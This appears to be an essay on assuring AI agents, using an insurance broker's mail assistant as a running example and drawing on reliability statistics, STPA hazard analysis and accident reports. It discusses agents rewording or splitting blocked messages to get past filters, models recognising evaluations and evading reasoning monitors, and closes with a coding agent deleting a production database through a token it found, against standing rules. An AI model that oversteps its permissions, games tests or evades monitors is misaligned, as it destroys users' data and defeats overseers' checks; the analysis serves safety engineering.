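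Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but if a system receives only one a day, and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same target falls to about 16 months. This may not help with an agent that makes a few important decisions a day, because somebody also has to judge whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on*, observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong. For the assistant, the oracle must detect a misleading sentence about a lapsed policy. Testers may well use another language model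 for this. If that model never detects a certain kind of error, the recorded count of such errors stays at zero however often the assistant makes them.

### Confidence that does not come from tests

Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in a form that shows what is missing. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it survives a further t hours is

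t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another thousand. The assessor can be 95% sure of failure-free operation for only about the next 53 hours. Anyone who claims much more must have had strong confidence in the system before the test.

Aircraft engineers can predict reliability well beyond the hours they have tested because they know how their software works. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical systems, explain the reasoning in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Assessors first examine the requirements, design and code until they are, say, 95% confident that the software contains no relevant faults. Then n failure-free hours can support a prediction of about 10n more. The manufacturer also doesn't need to predict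 a billion flight hours on the first day. A small new fleet might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 failure-free hours of testing would support, and each year without failures then supports the prediction for the next. This reasoning fails if conditions change or if the initial confidence was misplaced.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, because a model's inner workings come from training on examples and developers cannot inspect them in the necessary detail. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they conclude that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted black box and check it from outside. They argue that training reduces bad outputs but leaves huge numbers of individually rare defects, the kind that testing is worst at finding. They call the alignment of opaque models an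 intractable problem.

Their argument is a strong reason not to rely on a clean test record alone, but it is less reassuring about what to do instead. They concede that for an agent that handles correspondence, it is hard to define a correct result or check for one, and they expect many of the checkers to use AI as well.

A theory of intent could in principle supply the missing confidence. If an engineer could establish that a model avoids disclosing files in all the circumstances it might encounter, a modest test would support a strong claim, much as it does for an aircraft. But the theory would have to be about as trustworthy as an aircraft engineer's knowledge of the code, and according to Bloomfield and Rushby, nobody has one that comes close.

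### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the software engineer Jeffrey Snover argues that people throughout the debate are looking for safety in the wrong place. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether a single hard disk is safe without saying what it is for. A system that keeps a hospital's only records on that disk is dangerous, but the same disk is acceptable as one of many, with copies in three data centres and software that checks them every six hours. Engineers have always built dependable systems from cheap parts that fail, and Snover regards an AI model as the newest such part. He thinks engineers should measure how it fails, decide which failures matter, and design around those.

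His clearest example is an app that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". It makes no difference how intelligent the model inside is or what it is "thinking". The bound on losses applies here too, because the app has so few permitted actions that even the worst is harmless, and the bound holds without any statistics.

An agent that writes letters cannot be confined so tightly, so its owner has to combine safeguards that each let something through. Suppose the broker installs a filter that scans outgoing mail, a second model that reviews each message, and a member of staff who looks it over. Each misses one bad message in a hundred. If they miss independently, all three miss the same message with probability

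0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. A tester can confirm each of the three rates with a few thousand trials, so the multiplication seems to give for almost nothing a figure that would otherwise take three million.

That saving depends entirely on failures being independent, and Snover warns that a hurricane can destroy two data centres if both are in Miami. Physical separation often makes independence a fair assumption for hardware, but it is harder to defend for mistakes of reasoning.

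Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, running them together and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, without discussing the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the experimenters then ran all of them on the same million inputs.

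Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), from the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

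The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases on a machine of limited precision. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had made inaccurate statements. The blog Shape of Code suggests that using students may have raised the error rate, since later studies found lower rates, but other researchers confirmed that failures were correlated.

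Shared misconceptions are only part of the explanation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even versions developed separately tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the broker's three safeguards always catch the easy 98% of bad messages, but each independently misses half of the hard 2%. Each safeguard still misses one bad message in a hundred, but all three miss 2% × ½ × ½ × ½, or one in 400. That is 2,500 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates, and testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference.

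Testing the versions together would reveal it in this example, because one in 400 is common enough to observe. Butler and Finelli show that testing would not reveal it at the reliability levels aircraft need. In one of their cases, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts a joint failure about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate were once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

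In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used tools from five suppliers, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been below one.

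Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment ran into ambiguities, and they thought it did not cause the shared failures in their own experiment. If Ron and colleagues are right, adding suppliers won't remove the problem, because an ambiguous instruction from the broker can cause faults in every safeguard whose designer relied on it.

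Several studies find that AI systems are weaker checks on one another because they tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this tendency to be stronger among accurate models and models from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model.

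This evidence doesn't refute Snover's method, but his arithmetic needs care. The broker should probably prefer safeguards that fail for different reasons, such as a program that compares addresses and a person who reads the letter itself instead of the assistant's summary.

### Three safeguards and 100,000 attempts

Suppose the broker achieves real independence, and each attempt to send a forbidden message has exactly a one-in-a-million chance of passing all three safeguards. An assistant that makes one attempt and gives up is then very safe. If it instead tries 100,000 different routes, with the same chance on each, the probability that at least one succeeds is

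1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

If safeguards have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one failure in a million attempts is about 63%. The safeguards don't have to get weaker for this to happen, and the agent doesn't have to be malicious. The agent may just be trying to finish a task, so when the system refuses a message, it rewords it, splits it in two, changes the format or looks for another tool. A program that generated variations at random would have the same chance of getting through.

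An agent that learns from refusals can succeed in far fewer attempts. If it can tell which safeguard stopped it, and can reuse whatever got it past the earlier ones, it needs about 100 attempts for each safeguard, or 300 altogether, while blind search needs a million on average. An agent that can recognise the weak route from the start may need only one attempt.

A measured failure rate can mislead if the tester measures failures per attempt but the business cares about failures per task. A tester who stops each trial at the first refusal will never see what the agent does at the fiftieth. The trials have to let the agent continue as long as it could in real use.

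The broker can also limit persistence without understanding why the assistant persists. If it suspends the assistant after ten refused attempts, the chance of a breach in that task falls to about one in 100,000. Attempts must also be limited across the whole system, because 10,000 tasks with ten attempts each bring the total back to 100,000 and the risk back to 9.5%. The limit helps less when the safeguards share blind spots. If the chance of a breach is one in 400 per attempt, ten attempts carry a risk of about 2.5%.

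### When the opponent responds to the defence

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. Engineers had long used probabilistic risk analysis to assess reactors and other machines. They lay out chains of events as a tree, estimate the probability of each branch and multiply the probabilities along each path. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Homeland Security applied related methods to people who plan attacks.

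Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticised a formula that several official methods used to decide which sites to protect. One problem is that multiplying averages ignores how the factors vary together. Suppose an office leaves its door unlocked on half of all nights and keeps $10,000 in the building on half of all nights, but never both on the same night. The averages multiply to an expected loss of $2,500 for each attempted burglary, although a burglar would never find any money. For a second office that always holds $10,000 and leaves its door unlocked one night in ten, the formula gives $1,000. Anyone using the formula to decide where to install new locks would therefore choose the first office, even though only the second could lose money.

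The other difficulty is that attackers react. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, makes this objection to the department's 2006 bioterrorism assessment. The assessment modelled terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage an attack would do. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) also contrasts natural or engineering hazards with people who can observe a weakness and change their plans.

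The broker could make this mistake too. Suppose that 90% of past attempts to extract customer files arrived by email and 10% in uploaded claim forms. Blocking email may hardly reduce the risk, because attackers can switch to claim forms. It would remove 90% of the risk if these shares were fixed, like the frequencies of storms.

Cox favoured models with two levels, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with that response in mind, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* reports. One of the committee's proposals has this structure. If L(d, a) is the loss when the defender has chosen defence d and the attacker chooses attack a, the defender looks for the d that minimises

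the maximum of L(d, a) over all a.

Defenders of the older approach replied that small invented examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real terrorism problems. Their critics answered that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The critics' argument is logically stronger, since a formula that can rank two offices wrongly is not a safe general guide. But the defenders' practical concern had some merit. The committee did not yet know how long one of its alternatives, based on game theory, would take to compute for problems of realistic size, and it recommended exploring the new models in addition to event trees.

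An analyst can treat an attacker's decisions as uncertainties or as choices, and *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (2011) compares methods of both kinds on a single example. Neither approach fits AI agents well. An assistant that training has rewarded for closing enquiries may find another route when one is blocked, so treating its failures as random events is too optimistic. But assuming the worst case is too pessimistic, because the assistant isn't looking for the most damaging message it could send.

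The engineer would need a theory of intent to get a figure in between, because she would have to write down what the agent tends to pursue, work out which action best serves that goal under each defence, and calculate the resulting loss. The worst-case calculation doesn't need such a theory, for the same reason that the earlier bound on losses didn't. The committee relied on similar reasoning when it assumed that terrorists want to maximise the damage that the defender wants to minimise. If they want something else, the defender does better than the model predicts. A theory of intent is therefore useful when the worst-case defence costs too much, but an engineer who uses one to justify a cheaper defence takes on the risk that the theory is wrong.

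### A system that can recognise a test

All these statistics assume that the system behaves in tests as it does in use. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that, for ordinary programs, test inputs must be statistically representative of the inputs the program will receive in operation. An agent may also recognise a test, for example because the inbox has no old mail, and act differently.

The effect on the rule of three is easy to work out in a simple case. Let q be the failure rate in real use and r the share of tests that the agent recognises, and suppose it never fails in a test it has recognised. The tester then sees failures at a rate of only (1 − r)q, and n clean tests show that

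q ≤ 3 / ((1 − r)n), approximately.

If the assistant recognises 90% of the trial enquiries as trials, only 1,000 of the broker's 10,000 clean results count, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, the results give no bound, however many trials the broker runs.

This is a practical concern with current models. OpenAI reports its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in a system card. In passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model behaves worse when it believes a situation is real. But testers often look for signs of awareness in a model's written reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without writing that down, so counting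 these signs doesn't give a reliable upper limit on r.

An agent that recognizes a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, it may send the file because it infers that no real customer exists, in which case the test overstates the danger. To know which way to correct the result, the tester needs some idea of why the agent responds to the signs of a test, which is already a small part of a theory of intent.

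The broker can avoid some of this by making trials indistinguishable from work. For example, the office could run the assistant on copies of each day's real mail and hold back whatever it tries to send. This would test the assistant on the same enquiries it will face in use, and it would have few clues that nobody receives its replies. The method works well for single letters but less well for long exchanges, because customers cannot respond to an answer they never see.

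## Hazard analysis and its model of the controller

Reliability tests count the assistant's errors, but a file can also reach the wrong person when every part of the system works. Suppose a couple gave the broker one email address when they took out a joint policy, and have since separated. The wife asks for a copy of her medical report, and the assistant sends it to the recorded address, which only her husband now reads. The records match what the couple supplied, the gateway applied its rule correctly, and the assistant did what the wife asked.

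Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built a theory of accidents around cases of this kind. She presented it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* and at book length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Engineers who use her theory routinely describe machines as having goals and beliefs, so it is useful for judging how much of a theory of intent safety engineering already contains.

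### Accidents in which nothing broke

Older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the weakened metal bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone nearby. If all accidents happened that way, engineers could prevent them by making each part more reliable or by putting barriers between one event and the next.

Leveson argues that reliability and safety are different properties. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability in isolation, as the probability that it meets its specification over time under given conditions. The valve's safety depends on the plant around it. She compares the valve to a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded mall but much less safe in the mall.

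The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The software had to shut down the spacecraft's descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors on its legs detected a landing. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated the signals as a landing and stopped the engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the device disabled them, and they blocked the ferry system until tow trucks arrived.

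In Leveson's theory, STAMP, losses like these occur because nothing effectively enforced a constraint on the system's behaviour. The lander's constraint was that the engines stay on until the craft reaches the surface, and the broker's is that nobody receives a file they are not entitled to see. These constraints resemble the invariants of access-control theory, but Leveson lets many more things enforce them, including work procedures, managers, regulators and self-interest. The theory therefore covers whole organisations, but it gives up proof, because nobody can prove that a manager will always enforce a constraint.

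### The method in the broker's office

Leveson and Thomas describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a procedure based on this theory. The analyst starts by listing losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The broker might list the exposure of private information, a customer left without cover, and being unable to answer mail. The list should not mention causes such as "human error".

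The analyst then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses. Engineers at a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, so their hazard is any release of radioactive material. The broker cannot control what a stranger does with a customer's file, so the hazard is that the file has gone to someone not entitled to it. Another hazard is that a customer has received false information about their cover. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint by requiring that it not occur, and also specifies what must happen if the constraint is broken. For example, the office must detect a misdirected file and limit the damage.

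The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The broker instructs the assistant, sets its permissions and can suspend it, and receives logs and complaints. The assistant opens files and sends messages, and receives mail and the server's replies. Leveson and Thomas warn that an arrow shows only that a command can travel that way, not that anyone will obey it. In this office, the diagram would already show a gap, because no arrow carries information about a separation to the customer records.

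The analyst now looks for contexts in which each command would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call the results unsafe control actions and sort them into four categories, which they describe as provably complete.

| Command | Not given | Given in the wrong context | Given at the wrong time | Lasts too long or ends too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant sends a customer's file | A specialist never gets a file that a claim depends on | The recipient is not entitled to the file | The file goes out before the office records a new address | Does not apply, since sending is a single act |
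| Broker suspends the assistant | The assistant keeps working after it has begun to leak files | Urgent claims are waiting and nobody else can answer them | The broker acts after the files have gone | The assistant resumes before anyone has found the cause |

The context has to describe the real situation, not the controller's beliefs about it. Writing "the assistant sends the file when it mistakes the recipient for the customer" would be an error at this stage, because the false belief is a cause, and the analyst identifies causes later. The table would therefore be the same for a sound, confused or malicious assistant.

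The analyst turns to causes in the last step, writing loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could occur. The assistant may have wrong information about the situation, perhaps because nobody told the office about the separation. Its rule for choosing actions may be bad, perhaps because training rewarded it for closing enquiries quickly. The broker may have given it a harmful instruction. Or it may send the right message, but the mail server forwards it to somebody else. To cover security, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could have deliberately created each cause, for example by planting an instruction in an email. The earlier steps are the same for accidents and attacks.

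Some remedies work whichever scenario is true. If the assistant can no longer attach files, and customers download them from a website with their own passwords, then a stale address, a bad instruction and a forwarding rule all become much less dangerous. The scenario about training is harder to guard against, since an assistant with that habit might still paste the report into its reply. The broker must then either stop the assistant from reading medical files, which makes it less useful, or find out whether it has that habit.

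### A goal, a rule, a model and feedback

*Engineering a Safer World* gives four conditions for controlling a process. The controller must have a goal, such as keeping a temperature at its set point. It must be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to observe its state. Leveson and Thomas add the control algorithm, the rule that selects the next command. The whole arrangement fits in two lines. Let g be the goal, m the model, y the latest feedback and u the command. Then

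m′ = h(m, y)

u = f(g, m′),

where h is the way the controller updates its model and f is its rule for choosing a command. In a thermostat, y is the sensor reading, m′ is the estimated temperature, and f turns on the heating whenever m′ is below g. A pilot fits the same scheme, with training and experience in place of a circuit. The office assistant fits it too. Its feedback is the text it receives, and its model includes whatever it takes to be true about the person writing.

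Safety engineers freely use words for mental states in this scheme. Leveson and Thomas define the process model as the controller's "internal beliefs". In one of their scenarios, an aircraft's brake computer fails to brake after landing because it "believes" the aircraft has already stopped. This can happen when the anti-skid system makes the wheel-speed signal drop briefly to zero and the computer misreads the drop. Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) likewise labels the process model "beliefs" and applies the term to a computer that shuts off a spacecraft's thrusters too early. The belief is a stored value that affects the next command. It helps the engineer predict a failure before anyone has seen it, which is all Dennett's test requires. The engineer does not need to ask whether a brake computer is conscious.

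According to Leveson and Thomas, controllers always give commands to achieve a goal, and this applies to a brake controller with very narrow responsibilities as well as to air traffic control. Systems safety therefore seems to use a functional account of goals and to need no account of mind.

Leveson's book supports that reading for machines, but less clearly for people. She distinguishes a goal, which is an end state, from a motive, which explains why someone chose it. If a driver skids in a snowstorm, the goal may have been to get home quickly, and the motive may have been that guests were coming to dinner. She warns that investigators cannot observe either directly. An operator may sweep the floor because it is dirty, because the supervisor is watching, or to keep busy while the machine is broken. She still wants accident models to include the possible goals and motives behind human behaviour,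 which are more than stored values and set points.

The analyst can avoid that difficulty with ordinary machines because engineers choose their goals and write them down. Nobody wrote down the assistant's machine goal, which came out of training and may differ from what the broker or supplier intended. Leveson and Thomas say a controller may give an unsafe command because of a physical failure, a bad rule, an unsafe command from another controller or a false process model. They don't list a wrong goal separately, so the analyst would have to record it as a bad rule. She can therefore use STPA to record a suspicion that the assistant cares too much about closing enquiries, but not to test it.

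The broker is also a controller, and the assistant is part of the process the broker controls. By Leveson's conditions, the broker therefore needs a model of the assistant good enough to estimate what each command will do. A safeguard requires more of a theory of intent the more it depends on the agent's cooperation. The broker can cut off the assistant's mail account knowing only that the server will refuse the assistant's messages. But to rely on a new written instruction, the broker has to predict how the assistant will interpret it, and whether the assistant will still follow it when a customer pushes hard for an answer.

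*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) lists an AI's goals, capabilities and awareness of its situation among the things that a human controller's model can get wrong. In one of its scenarios, the designers intended one objective, training rewarded a slightly different one, and no test told the two apart. The analysis helps show where a false belief about an AI's goals would do harm, but it does not try to solve alignment and leaves open how to correct that belief.

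### A coding agent inside an AI company

The most detailed of these studies, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), analyses a coding agent with much more power than the broker's. The coding agent works inside a company that develops advanced AI and can change the company's own software. The study defines loss of control, without mentioning the agent's goals, as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

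Carlucci and colleagues considered several better-known methods before choosing their own. A fault tree works back from an accident to the failures that could combine to produce it. They set this method aside because it is designed to find failed components and a clear triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may have neither. They also rejected numerical risk models, for three reasons. Nobody has an established way of breaking loss of control into steps that an analyst could assign probabilities to, there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, and they considered measurements of propensity too immature to use as inputs. The third reason counts against the hope that measured propensities will soon be enough for the largest risks.

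Carlucci and colleagues used three methods instead. In the first, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, they treated developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant regulations as an early design document, and checked each control loop for missing parts. They recorded about 50 gaps in a control structure with 21 rows. Some concern whether a safeguard is adequate, such as whether a monitor that may take 30 minutes can keep up with a fast agent. Others concern who is in charge. Four control actions had no named owner:

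- maintaining the access policy
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI
- reporting incidents

The documents also name someone who can expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may well have assigned these jobs internally, so the gaps in the public record may not exist in practice.

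One study used STPA to examine the command to shut down a running agent. The command can come too late even if nothing is broken, because a warning waits in a queue or the staff see the danger but the approval procedure takes too long. A better theory of the agent's intent would do little to shorten either delay.

For the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they looked at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. They described four patterns:

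- Staff grant more exceptions, remove alarms that never go off and review more code in the same time, so several safeguards weaken together.
- The company installs a new model while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- Tests and documentation written by the agent gradually become the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before its code, and then tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

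None of these patterns requires an agent with a strategy, so they are good evidence that some serious risks can be analysed without a theory of intent. But FRAM assumes that everyone and everything involved is doing its best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent adapting its behaviour to evade its monitors would violate that assumption, so the method does rely on an assumption about intent.

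### How much the desk studies cover

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysed a similar agent, whose developers fear that it might send out secret code. He started from a published outline of a safety argument and looked for causes that it had left implicit. He found technical causes, such as a memory reset that does not work, and human and organisational ones, such as managers who delay a shutdown because a project is urgent. He concluded that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The original outline did not aim to be exhaustive, so it was fairly easy to improve on, and Mylius does not claim that other systematic methods would have done worse than STPA.

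Barrett and colleagues covered a narrower system in a more general way. For a single loop between a human controller and a process containing an AI, they tabulated how each part could contribute to a loss of control. They then tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and many rows applied. They left out groups of interacting agents, AI systems that act as controllers, and everything before deployment. They do not claim that any method of hazard analysis finds every hazard.

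These are desk studies, so they cannot show how often any of the hazards occurs or whether fixing one would reduce losses. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their hazards because a ranking made from public documents would look more precise than it is. They also expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same sources. They used language models to generate some candidate scenarios, which may have affected what they considered. The lack of inside information weakens the FRAM analysis most, because FRAM users are supposed to watch people at work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should go.

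STPA has a longer record outside AI. Leveson and Thomas report that in comparisons with older methods it found every scenario the others found and many more, at lower cost, though they are not neutral because the method is their own. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Discovering these defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Both Mylius and Carlucci and colleagues want developers to apply these methods to real AI systems using inside information, which would be a much better test.

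### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control advanced AI without first solving alignment, by using established methods from systems safety, computer security and related fields. Their examples include fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, and least privilege. They expect the main defences against a misaligned system to lie outside the model and to be largely the same as those against human attackers.

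They answer worries about goals by pointing to how organisations adopt machines. A system has to perform well where less is at stake before a firm trusts it with important decisions, and one that interpreted commands absurdly literally would fail at that stage. They treat deception by a model as an engineering problem, and call catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

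That argument works well for a system that is obviously foolish, but less well for the one Bengio and colleagues describe. That system's wrong goal shows only after deployment, so it would do well at every stage and be given more authority. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dispute other parts of the case. They doubt that organisations will be slow to adopt AI in risky work, and they deny that control without alignment will be enough for systems much more capable than people.

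In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of both sides agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now describe AI as transformative, expect rapid improvement to continue, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence. Their case for outside safeguards therefore does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

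It does require organisations to maintain those safeguards, and Leveson's work gives some reason to doubt that they will. She holds that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as people under competitive and financial pressure make local decisions that each seem sensible. In her view, designers can predict and prevent this drift, or managers can detect it by watching for early signs, but someone must be responsible for doing so. The broker may well suspend the assistant after ten refused messages in the first month. After a year without a lost file, the limit will seem a nuisance that delays urgent claims, and someone in the office will probably increase it.

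## Accident reports, from radiotherapy machines to AI agents

Real accidents allow a more direct test than desk studies. For each accident, an engineer can ask what would have prevented the harm and whether choosing that remedy required knowing what the system was pursuing. Two of the best-documented cases involve ordinary software, which nobody suspects of having developed a goal its designers did not specify.

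### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours, it fired a beam of electrons, which magnets spread out to a safe concentration. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that produced X-rays, and a filter evened them out. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. The main hazard was that the strong beam could come on without the target and filter in front of it.

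The Therac-20, an older model, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off unless the equipment was in order. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), used software for most of these protections and left out some of the hardware. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL estimated the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, apparently without considering programming errors.

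In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time its program did not register changes. The screen showed the correction, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The dose meters could not measure so strong a beam and gave readings that were far too low, so the operator pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident. Three weeks after the accident, the same error overdosed a second patient at the hospital, who also died. The hospital's physicist and the operator then found the cause, but the physicist had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the error at will.

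The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different error, so correcting the Tyler error alone would not have prevented it. The program skipped its check of the turntable whenever a counter was at zero. The counter went up by one on each pass but could count only to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. An operator entered a command at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

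AECL's final changes included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software does. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that nobody could be sure of having found every software error, but that he was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences. Engineers specifying the circuit had to know which doses injure people, but not why the software had triggered them.

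The Therac-20 provides the best evidence that hardware of this kind works, because its software also contained the Tyler error. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 edited their entries in unusual ways, and the machine sometimes blew fuses three times a week. A physicist there eventually traced the blown fuses to this error, which was only a nuisance because the protective circuits had kept the beam off each time. This is close to a controlled experiment, since the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared a programming error and the important difference between them was the interlocks. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, cites the two machines to support her view that safety depends on the surrounding system.

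### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a trading firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

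Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In 2012, they planned to delete Power Peg and reused its old switch to turn on a new feature. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the work.

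When trading opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter. It responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of orders to the market, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but staff did not generally read such messages.

Simply comparing the shares customers had ordered with the shares the router was trading would have caught the fault. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. An automatic spending limit would also have contained the damage. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of excess shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, together more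 than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC found that Knight had broken its market access rule by lacking these controls.

The comparison depends on the authorised purpose, because someone has to record how many shares each customer wants. To set the spending limit, the firm needs to know only how much it can afford to lose. An engineer who believed the router was trying to ruin Knight could have installed the same limit.

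### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database, which its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published a detailed account the next day.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. When it found a mismatch in login details, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions across the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Railway's interface carried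 out the request without asking for confirmation, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

Crane says that both Cursor's own prompt and the project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He concludes that such prompts are only advisory, and that the tokens and interfaces must enforce the limits.

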